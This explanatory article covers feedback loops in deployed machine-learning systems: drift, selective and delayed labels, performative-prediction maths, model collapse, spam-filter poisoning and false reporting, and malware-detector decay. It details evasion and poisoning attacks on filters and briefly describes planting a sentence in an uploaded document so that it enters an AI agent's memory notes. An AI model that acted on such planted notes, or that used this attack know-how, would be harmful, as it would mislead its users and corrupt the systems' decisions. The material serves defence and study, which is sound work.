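# Feedback loops in AI systems that run for a long time or face adversaries who adapt

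## How a deployed AI system learns from its own use

An AI system has a feedback loop when its outputs affect the data, instructions or ratings that it later receives or is trained on. Most AI systems that stay in service for long have at least one. A spam filter moves messages out of the inbox, users complain about some of its choices, and their complaints shape the next version. An AI agent (a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps) writes notes during one task and reads them during the next.

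Developers build feedback loops on purpose, because the world keeps changing after a model's training data end. A correcting loop reduces errors each time round, as when users' corrections improve a mail filter. A reinforcing loop enlarges an error each time round, as when the filter hides a kind of message, receives no complaints because nobody has read the hidden mail, and then hides more of it. Outsiders can also add to the system's future training data by sending mail, filling in a form or clicking a rating.

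### The four steps of the loop

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied a real bank that let people open accounts on its website and used a model to screen the applications for fraud. The case covered more than 500,000 applications over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent.

1. The system acts. The model scores each application, and the bank blocks those that score above a cut-off.
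2. The world responds. Honest customers start paying bills from their new accounts, blocked applicants go to another bank, and a fraudster tries again with a different email address.
3. Some of the response enters the bank's records as labels. A label is the recorded right answer for an example, here "fraud" or "legitimate".
4. The bank updates the system, and the next application meets the changed version.

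An update can change the model's weights, its filter rules or an agent's memory. Retraining changes the weights, which are the numbers the model uses to turn an application into a score. It needs many labelled examples, and the new weights are hard for a person to interpret. Adding a filter rule is quicker. An analyst who notices forty applications from one street address can write a rule that holds any more from that address for review. If the bank uses an agent to handle applications, the update may be a note in the agent's memory, such as a note that payslips from a certain employer are genuine. The agent reads the note when it handles later applications, so its decisions can change even though the weights don't. One false note may cause a run of bad decisions, whereas one false label among half a million would usually have little effect on the retrained model.

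### Why the data change

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the right answers to them. Much of it is unintentional. Each September, for example, more students apply for bank accounts, so the typical application looks different even if the same application is no more likely to be fraudulent than before. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines virtual drift as a change in the distribution of inputs that need not change the relation between inputs and right answers. In real drift, that relation changes. A brand-new email address on an application might have been harmless last year but be a strong sign of fraud this year. A bank can detect virtual drift from the applications alone, but it typically needs labels to detect real drift.

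Drift can be abrupt, gradual (old and new patterns coexist for a while), or incremental (one pattern slowly turns into another). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that old patterns may also return with the seasons. The survey also notes that some writers call virtual drift "data drift" and use "concept drift" only for real drift.

An AI system's predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts a high risk of default for some customers. The lender charges them more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves less accurate. When a navigation app recommends the fastest road, drivers follow the advice and the road fills up. Some American school districts predict which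 pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. If the help works, the prediction looks wrong afterwards. Anyone who retrained the model on those outcomes without recording who had received help would conclude that the warning signs were harmless.

Finally, some people want the system to fail. An adaptive attacker observes how the system responds and changes the attack accordingly. For example, a fraudster sends the bank ten slightly different applications and notes which ones get through.

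A bank may not be able to tell from its records alone why the applications it receives have changed. A surge of applications from one email provider could come from a student promotion, from customers pushed towards that provider by the bank's own rules, or from a fraud ring. The cause matters because retraining can correct for a one-time drift, but an attacker who adapts can probe each retrained model.

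Evasion, one of attackers' two basic methods, means shaping an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Pombal and colleagues simulated it by adding two artificial columns to the bank's data that made fraud in one group of applicants easy to detect during the training months. By the test months, the simulated fraudsters had adapted, and the columns no longer carried any information. Of the 50 models compared, those that had performed best before the change were no longer the best after it, because they had relied mostly on the two columns and missed useful patterns elsewhere in the data. The experiment shows that a model can have a weakness that no test on last month's data will reveal, though the size of the loss in performance depends on how the simulated fraudsters behave.

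Poisoning means planting data that later causes a model or an agent's memory to go wrong. A patient fraudster could open twenty accounts that share some unusual feature and use them honestly for six months. The bank would label all twenty "legitimate", and the next round of training would teach the model that the feature is a good sign. Spammers do something similar when they report their own messages as "not spam". With an agent, an attacker could plant a sentence in an uploaded document that ends up in the agent's notes. Evasion can also poison the training data, because a fraudulent application that gets past the model is recorded as legitimate until the loss is discovered, and any retraining before then teaches the model that similar applications are legitimate.

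### Labels that never come, and labels that come late

Most of the difficulty arises because the third step covers only some cases. When the bank blocks an application, no account is opened, so nobody finds out whether the applicant was a fraudster. Selective labels are labels that exist only for the cases the system chose to act on or look at. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether that person would have come back for trial. Urn models of police patrols centre on the same gap in the data.

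Banks often assume that the model was right about the applications it blocked, so they record each one as a fraud and train the next model on it. Pombal and colleagues simulated four rounds of this practice on the bank's data. They measured the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the model wrongly flags. Banks commonly cap this rate at 5%, because wrongly flagged customers tend to leave. In each round the researchers set the cut-off to give a rate of 5% on the recorded labels. On the true labels, which the researchers had but a working bank would not, the rate among older applicants rose from 8% to 30%. The loop reinforces itself because each honest applicant the model blocks becomes a training example of a fraudster. Dropping the oldest training data somewhat narrowed the gap between the recorded and true rates, but seemed to widen the difference between age groups.

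Even labels that do arrive may arrive late. Label delay is the time between a system's decision and the arrival of the right answer. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured it in a working system for card payments, where human investigators check alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud. Investigators had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraudulent payment and 30% within a day. They blocked most of the rest within a week to ten days. Some frauds were discovered only when cardholders complained, sometimes weeks later. Thieves use the stolen card during this delay, often making several more payments within minutes.

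When labels arrive late, the system keeps making the same mistakes for longer after the world has changed. *What Changed? (2026)* reports that one drift detector needed 1,300 samples to register real drift with prompt labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 with labels 2,000 samples late. Detection of virtual drift, which uses no labels, did not slow down. In a small experiment in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), a classifier went through three abrupt drifts. Late labels lengthened the periods in which its accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question was below 50%, which is worse than chance.

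A system that detects credit card fraud can learn from investigators' verdicts and cardholders' reports. Investigators give verdicts quickly, but only on the alerts they have time to check. Cardholders report fraud in payments the system let through, but these reports come late. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that trains one classifier on each source and combines their scores in a weighted sum. This is a sensible compromise, though neither source covers payments that the bank refused outright.

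### The mathematics of retraining

Economists have long asked whether a forecast can come true after it has changed what people do. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that retells this history, illustrates the argument with a square that has the forecast on one axis and the resulting outcome on the other. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast and the outcome agree.

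Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the question into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their notation θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example Z. Retraining then follows this rule:

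θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

The developer collects data while the current model is running, then retrains by picking the model that best fits those data. A model is performatively stable, or a stable point, if retraining this way produces the same model.

Suppose the bank forecasts how many of next month's applications, per thousand, it will record as fraud. If the forecast had no influence, this number would average 10. But when staff expect more fraud, they block more applications, and the bank records each blocked application as fraud. Suppose the recorded number averages 10 + e × forecast, where e is the strength of the forecast's influence, and each retraining sets the forecast to the last average. The bank starts with a forecast of 0.

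| Retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 6.25 |
| Settles at | 20 | never | 6.67 |

With e = 0.5, the gap between the forecast and 20 halves at every retraining. With e = 1.2, the forecast rises by more each time. By the seventeenth retraining it would exceed 1,000 frauds per 1,000 applications, so in a real bank something outside the formula, presumably a manager, would have to stop it. The last column shows a self-defeating forecast, such as one that prompts the bank to announce stricter checks, which deter fraudsters. This forecast alternately rises and falls, then settles below 10.

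The general condition of Perdomo and colleagues rests on three quantities. The sensitivity ε says how far the data distribution can move, at most, for each unit of change in the model. The number γ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, which is what holds the retrained model in place. The number β describes how strongly a shift in the data can tug on the model during training. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

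ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the bank's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition says that e must lie between −1 and 1. That agrees with the table.

The guarantee does not hold without these assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise warns that retraining can quickly become unstable where the response is not continuous. This is a problem in practice because a cut-off creates such a discontinuity, where a tiny change in score decides whether an applicant gets an account.

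The theory also assumes that the same model θ always produces the same data distribution D(θ), whatever came before. It can therefore describe adaptive attackers as long as they respond only to the current model. In one of the 2020 paper's simulations, loan applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk without changing their actual ability to repay. Modeling a fraud ring that has learned from last year's filter requires one of the later extensions of the framework.

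A system can converge on a bad result. With e = 0.5, the bank ends up forecasting 20 frauds per thousand and recording 20. The forecast matches the records exactly, but half of the recorded frauds are honest people who were recorded as frauds because of the forecast. Without the forecast's influence the figure was 10, and nothing in the later data indicates this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Perdomo (2025) proved a stronger result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showing that predictions can match outcomes under every test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation between people.

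A stable model may not have the lowest loss in use. Perdomo and colleagues show this with coins biased towards heads or tails, where the model's own scores increase the bias. If the natural bias is 0.2 and the strength of the model's influence is 0.1, retraining settles at a parameter of about 0.22, but the loss is lowest at 0.25. The larger parameter gives a lower loss because it makes the coins more biased and hence easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. When the influence is weak and the loss well behaved, the two solutions are close together, so the difference matters most for systems that strongly influence the people they make predictions about.

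All of these results assume that the developer sees the outcome for everyone. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) removed that assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* and found that retraining only on accepted cases can end as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even when the model has no influence on anyone's behaviour. In lending terms, their proof uses a tiny population of applicants who would all repay. One in ten belongs to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one parameter, and increasing it raises the predicted chance of repayment for A and lowers it for B. With labels for everyone, the best value is zero, which treats the groups alike. At any value above zero, however, the lender accepts only group A, so all its labels are "repaid" and retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum. The lender keeps rejecting the nine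 in ten applicants who belong to group B, and its records contain no evidence that they would have repaid.

The same paper tests a remedy in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round. For rejected applicants, the method assumes the worst outcome within known limits. Over 400 rounds, it stayed closer than the alternatives to a model trained on repayment outcomes for every applicant. Reusing data from earlier rounds had almost no effect. The limits depend on how quickly the chance of repayment changes between similar applicants. This can't be learned from accepted cases alone, so the paper estimates it from a small set of applicants accepted at random. A bank that screens for fraud could do the same, but it would knowingly let some fraudsters in.

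### Models that train on the output of models

Generative models form a feedback loop when their output is used to train their successors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a synthetic copy of the dataset, trained the next model on the copy, and repeated the process. Quality fell over the generations, which they call model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, because a sample of the model's output is likely to miss them and the next model learns only from that sample. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most earlier experiments discarded the old data each round, whereas real training sets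 grow. In their tests on short stories, language models got worse when synthetic text replaced the original data, but not when it was added to it. Image models deteriorated even when the original data was kept, but much more slowly. The dispute has continued, partly because researchers use eight different definitions of model collapse, according to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that synthetic data may strengthen what a model already does well and weaken what it does badly. The most favourable recent evidence is *It's All Training* (2026), which describes models trained only on synthetic text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The version with 600 million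 parameters beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and one on educational documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Its training text came from a single round of generation based on human-written articles, so the result does not settle what happens over many rounds.

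## Spam filters: learning from users while spammers adapt

Mail providers rely heavily on their users for labels. Users click "report spam" on junk in the inbox and "not spam" on good mail in the spam folder, and the provider uses these clicks to update its filter. Spammers can open accounts and click the same buttons.

### From clicks to word scores

Early statistical filters counted how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the formulas of one of them, SpamBayes, a free program with over 700,000 downloads. For each word w, SpamBayes first calculates

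P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail gets 0.5. Two or three messages are weak evidence, so the filter then pulls the scores of rare words towards a starting guess x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the starting guess carries. To score a whole message, SpamBayes uses Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests, to combine the scores of up to 150 words. It uses only words with scores far from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. The result lies between 0 and 1. By default, the filter treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

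Suppose the filter has trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, with x = 0.5 and s = 1. In a new scam, spammers ask people to pay a customs fee on a parcel, and only three words in the message affect its score.

| | Spam / legitimate messages with the word | Score at the start | After 40 "report spam" clicks | After 40 "not spam" clicks as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "parcel" | 10 / 30 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
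| "customs" | 2 / 6 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| "fee" | 30 / 10 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Whole message | | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The filter first labels the scam "unsure". Then forty users report copies of it, the filter retrains on those copies as spam, and the next copy goes to the spam folder. In the last column, the spammer has sent forty more copies to accounts the spammer controls and clicked "not spam" on each. All three words now fall in the band that SpamBayes ignores, so the filter labels the scam "unsure" again. Honest users could have the same effect by clicking "not spam" on forty genuine parcel notices, and it's impossible to tell from the word counts alone which of the two happened.

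Large providers also use the clicks to judge senders. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's system by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes running totals of spam and legitimate mail for each sending address and domain, based on users' clicks and the filter's own classifications. Mail from senders with a very low reputation went straight to spam.

They also describe a problem of selective labels. Users click only when they think the filter has made a mistake, and many never click at all. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam is even harder to find, because many people hardly ever look in their spam folder. Missing reports also affect the figures Gmail gives senders. According to Google's help page *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a sender's rate of spam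 reports can drop suddenly from high to zero because Gmail has started putting the mail in the spam folder, where nobody reports it. A very bad sender can therefore have the same rate of zero as a very good one.

### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. This method adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, and labels the message as spam if the total exceeds a cut-off.

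The spammer can lower the total by changing the message, but every change reduces the spammer's gain. The best strategy is to find the set of changes that brings the message under the cut-off with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the value of a delivered message. Suppose a message is 3 points over the cut-off and each innocent word added to it takes off half a point, so six extra words are enough. If each word reduces the spammer's gain by 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, disguising this message is worthwhile, but disguising one that needs thirty extra words is not.

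A filter that knows these costs can work backwards. For each incoming message x′, it finds all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ given spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x given spam) over every x that the spammer would change into x′, plus P(x′ given spam) if the spammer would have sent x′ unchanged

The filter then uses this probability instead of the old one. If a few innocent words put a message just under the old cut-off, the message now counts as suspicious, because disguised spam ends up there.

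Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and one designed to counter spammers' disguises on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were undisguised, but all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The adapted filter missed 93 under the same attack. It also flagged slightly fewer legitimate messages than the ordinary filter, because it was designed on the assumption that spam would be disguised. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adapted filter missed 164.

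These results depend on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the training data are clean, and the spammer believes the ordinary filter is still in use. The researchers also let the two sides keep playing, with the spammer learning a fresh model of the filter each round. In the version where the spammer adds words, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The innocent words the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the next filter counted them as signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

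A filter tuned to past spam does badly against new spam because the spammer chooses whichever change hurts the current filter most. Spammers have added innocent words to get past Gmail's filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments. The spammer put an invisible one first and filled it with the names of reputable websites.

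Spammers also disguise words by replacing characters with ones that look similar. Google responded with RETVec, a small model that compares characters by their appearance. According to Google figures reported in TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail*, RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and reduced false positives by nearly 20%.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues studied a spammer who manipulates the filter's training data, which the spammer in the 2004 game never does. This spammer wants the filter to block legitimate mail, because people who keep finding good messages in the spam folder will eventually turn the filter off and then see all the spam.

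In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages filled with words that people use in ordinary mail. The attacker can't forge the labels, and every attack message enters the training data correctly labeled as spam. Training on these messages still damages the filter, because it learns to associate ordinary words with spam.

The effect follows from the formula. In a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones has a score of about 0.05. After 101 attack messages that contain the word, its score is about 0.51. The same number of attack messages raises the score of a rarer word, such as a client's name that appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, from about 0.05 to 0.90. The scores of rare words change most, and these words are often the ones that identify a message as legitimate.

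The experiment used a public collection of 92,189 emails, built on messages from the energy company Enron. The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of them, half of them spam, added attack messages, and then tested the filter on legitimate mail it had not seen. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and did more harm because it included slang and misspellings. With 101 Usenet attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack messages were far longer than ordinary mail. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the others combined, so a simple limit on message length would have made the attack much harder.

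A focused attack needs far less text. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its staff. In tests on 20 target messages, with 300 attack messages for each, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification 60% of the time.

The proposed defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it:

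1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail the filter already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five random draws, average the results, and discard the new message if the harm is large.

RONI caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. But RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because a focused attack targets one future message and the 50 test messages may not include anything like it.

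The defence also takes a lot of computation. Each candidate message requires up to ten small training runs and 500 test verdicts. A weekly batch of 10,000 messages therefore requires up to 100,000 training runs and five million verdicts, though reusing the same five draws for every candidate would nearly halve the work. A provider can't save effort by running the test on its full filter, because one message has a large effect on a filter trained on 21 messages but almost none on a filter trained on 10,000.

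A second defence, which adjusted the filter's cut-offs to the poisoned data, kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but left the filter "unsure" about almost all spam. These results come from a filter from the 2000s that relied entirely on word counts. By 2018, according to Bursztein, Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other methods, so an attacker had to get past all of them at once. The 36% figure doesn't apply to a system like that.

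### False reports

Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker who could also get messages labelled as legitimate would be more powerful, because such messages could help spam reach the inbox. The "not spam" button lets attackers do this, and spammers were already using it. In 2010 Microsoft sued the spammer Boris Mizhen and several of his companies, accusing them of gaming Hotmail's filter by marking their own messages "not spam" from phony accounts (Virus Bulletin, 2010).

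Spammers also used accounts stolen from real people to cast "not spam" votes, which kept the spammers' addresses in good standing for longer. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found 1.1 million accounts that had probably been hijacked for this purpose, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

Bursztein, an anti-abuse researcher at Google, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figures for how far they moved the classifier, so his account is evidence of how often attackers try, but not of how often they succeed.

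He recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. Before launch, engineers should run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large differences. They should also require the new version to classify a fixed, hand-checked set of messages correctly. This check should work against broad attacks, but like RONI it can miss attacks on kinds of messages that the set doesn't contain.

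Attackers can also use reports against other people, for example to get a competitor's messages blocked. Bursztein therefore advises against letting user feedback directly trigger a penalty. The same caution applies to other systems that learn from the public's ratings, including chatbots.

### How much to trust each reporter

Limiting each user's reports treats honest and dishonest users alike. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, proposed giving each user a trust score between 0 and 1, which the user never sees. Early reporters of what turns out to be spam gain trust, and users who click "not spam" on known spam lose it:

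after a good report: new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)

after a bad report: new trust = old trust − β × old trust

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, a new user's first three good reports raise their trust from 0 to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. One bad report then halves it. Users can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but they lose it for every bad report. The system groups near-identical messages into campaigns and blocks a campaign when the total trust of the users who reported it passes a threshold.

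The researchers simulated this on a month of data from a large mail provider. Users sent about 1.5 million spam reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports, which makes a false "not spam" campaign easier to mount because there are few honest votes to outweigh it. A group of 34,803 trusted users, under 1% of accounts, reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter, and tended to report sooner than other users. That share applies only if a single trusted report is enough to block a campaign. Coverage fell sharply when the system required several.

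The real data contained no one trying to cheat this system, so the researchers added simulated attackers, who made up 15% of 1,000 users. When trust was slow to gain and quick to lose (α = 0.1, β = 0.9), no attackers got into the trusted group, but 22% of honest users were also left out. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, every honest user got in, but attackers made up 14% of the group. The strict setting can't keep out patient attackers. At α = 0.1, with a trust threshold of 0.9, an account needs at least 22 days of good reports to qualify, and a spammer with many accounts can wait that long. Attackers who nearly always reported correctly got in, though they stayed below 20% of the group as long as they held a small share of all accounts.

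Cloudmark, a commercial filtering company that grew out of an open-source spam filter, describes a service for some 180 million people that gives more weight to users whose past reports have more often matched other people's. The company says this lets it act on the first few reports of a new attack.

Google publishes how spam reports affect senders, but not how much weight it gives each reporter. The *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, as it stood in August 2026, tells senders to keep their daily rate of user-reported spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Delivery gets worse gradually as the rate rises. Bulk senders, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, can't get Google's help with delivery problems while their rate is above 0.3%, and must stay below it for seven days in a row to qualify again. In November 2025 Gmail began enforcing its sender requirements more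 strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

A small number of complaints can be enough to reach the thresholds. If a newsletter reaches 10,000 inboxes in a day, 30 complaints put it at 0.3%, and those could in principle come from 30 fake subscribers. However, Google counts only mail delivered to the inboxes of "engaged" recipients, which presumably excludes accounts that exist only to complain.

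Google has also automated some of the checking of user reports. Its *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, describes a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam that blocks 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. A model that reads the reported message can catch a false report without information about the reporter, if the message itself looks like spam.

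### Spam written by language models

Spammers also have language models, which they can use for a more fluent version of the synonym attack from 2004. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites research in which generated and paraphrased messages got past filters more often than typical attacks. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which rewording messages with a language model substantially lowered detection by three widely used filters (Gmail's, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint) and by older machine-learning classifiers.

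However, *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) found that a classifier still worked well on machine-written phishing if it cleaned up the text first. But the test included only 43 messages written with ChatGPT and 45 with Llama. The models' safeguards had also made many of their attempts unconvincing, and criminals can choose models with weaker safeguards.

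All of these tests used messages that researchers prepared, so they show that filters that judge wording have become weaker, but they don't measure how much more spam reached people's inboxes in 2025 and 2026. Rewording a message doesn't improve the reputation of the address that sends it, and Gmail's sender rules rest largely on authentication and complaint rates. The greater danger may be to the feedback loop. Systems like the one Zheleva and colleagues tested apply one user's report to every near-identical copy of a message. If a spammer has a language model write each copy differently, a report on one copy may no longer help the filter recognise the next.

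## Malware detectors: how fast they age and what keeps them current

Few people can tell whether an app is stealing their passwords, so companies that detect malware (malicious software) depend on specialists for labels. Analysts take suspicious programs apart by hand or run them in a sealed test environment, but neither method works at large scale, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). Researchers get most of their labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on any file a visitor uploads. According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often upload early versions of their programs to the site and change the code until no scanner raises an alarm.

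Harmless apps also change with every update, so a detector trained on last year's apps soon goes out of date. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained one on a year of Android apps and saw its F1 score drop from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags:

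F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1.

### Testing in time order

Many researchers test detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all their apps, train on most of them, test on the rest, and repeat with a different part held back. A detector may therefore train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts members of almost every family into the training data. The detector then only has to recognise relatives of programs it trained on, whereas in real use new families keep appearing.

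*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters by retesting two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. DREBIN lists an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses in its code, and gives each feature a weight. MaMaDroid models which functions in the app call which others.

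| How the apps were split | DREBIN's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third split inflates the scores because a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by looking for functions that Android introduced only recently. Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

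1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third rule is needed because F1 depends on the mix of malicious and harmless apps. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it catches 80 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. With 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, the same detector scores 0.89. The effect on MaMaDroid was much larger. It scored 0.96 in the time-ordered test when malware made up 90% of both the training and test apps.

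Plotting a detector's F1 for each month after training gives a decay curve. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the curve in one number, the area under time (AUT):

AUT = the sum of (F1 in month k + F1 in month k+1) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1, divided by N − 1

Here N is the number of months. If F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 over three months, the AUT is 0.7. A detector that stays at 0.7 throughout has the same AUT, so it's worth looking at the F1 curve as well. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and a neural network that used the same features had 0.64. But DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, so a company that retrains often might reasonably prefer it.

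### The maintenance loop

A company can keep a detector current by repeating four steps, typically every month:

1. The current model scores the new apps.
2. A drift detector checks whether the model has started making more mistakes, or whether the new apps look unfamiliar.
3. A selection program ranks the new apps, and analysts label as many from the top of the list as they have time for.
4. The company adds these labels to the training data and retrains the model.

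Many research systems skip the second step and retrain every month regardless.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) detects drift by monitoring a model's error rate. It keeps a list of the model's recent verdicts, each marked right or wrong. It splits the list into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the error rates of the two parts. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older part. An error rate of 5% over a thousand apps followed by 20% over the next thousand would trigger it, but the same rates over twenty apps each would not, because a sample that small could show the difference by chance. ADWIN can count an error only once the correct label is available.

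Transcendent needs no new labels because it looks for unfamiliar apps and withholds the model's classification of them. Chen and colleagues explain that when the model classifies an app as harmless, Transcendent measures how much the app differs from the training data and does the same for a set of apps known to be harmless. The app's credibility is the share of those known apps that differ more than it does. If only 4 out of 200 do, its credibility is 2%, and the system can withhold the classification.

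A rejection rule leaves some apps unclassified, and someone still has to examine them. When Pendlebury and colleagues added one to DREBIN, it set aside 10,283 apps over two years, about one in seven, and the AUT on the rest rose from 0.58 to 0.72. Labelling only 709 apps and retraining DREBIN on them instead raised the AUT to 0.71. The rejection rule lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28.

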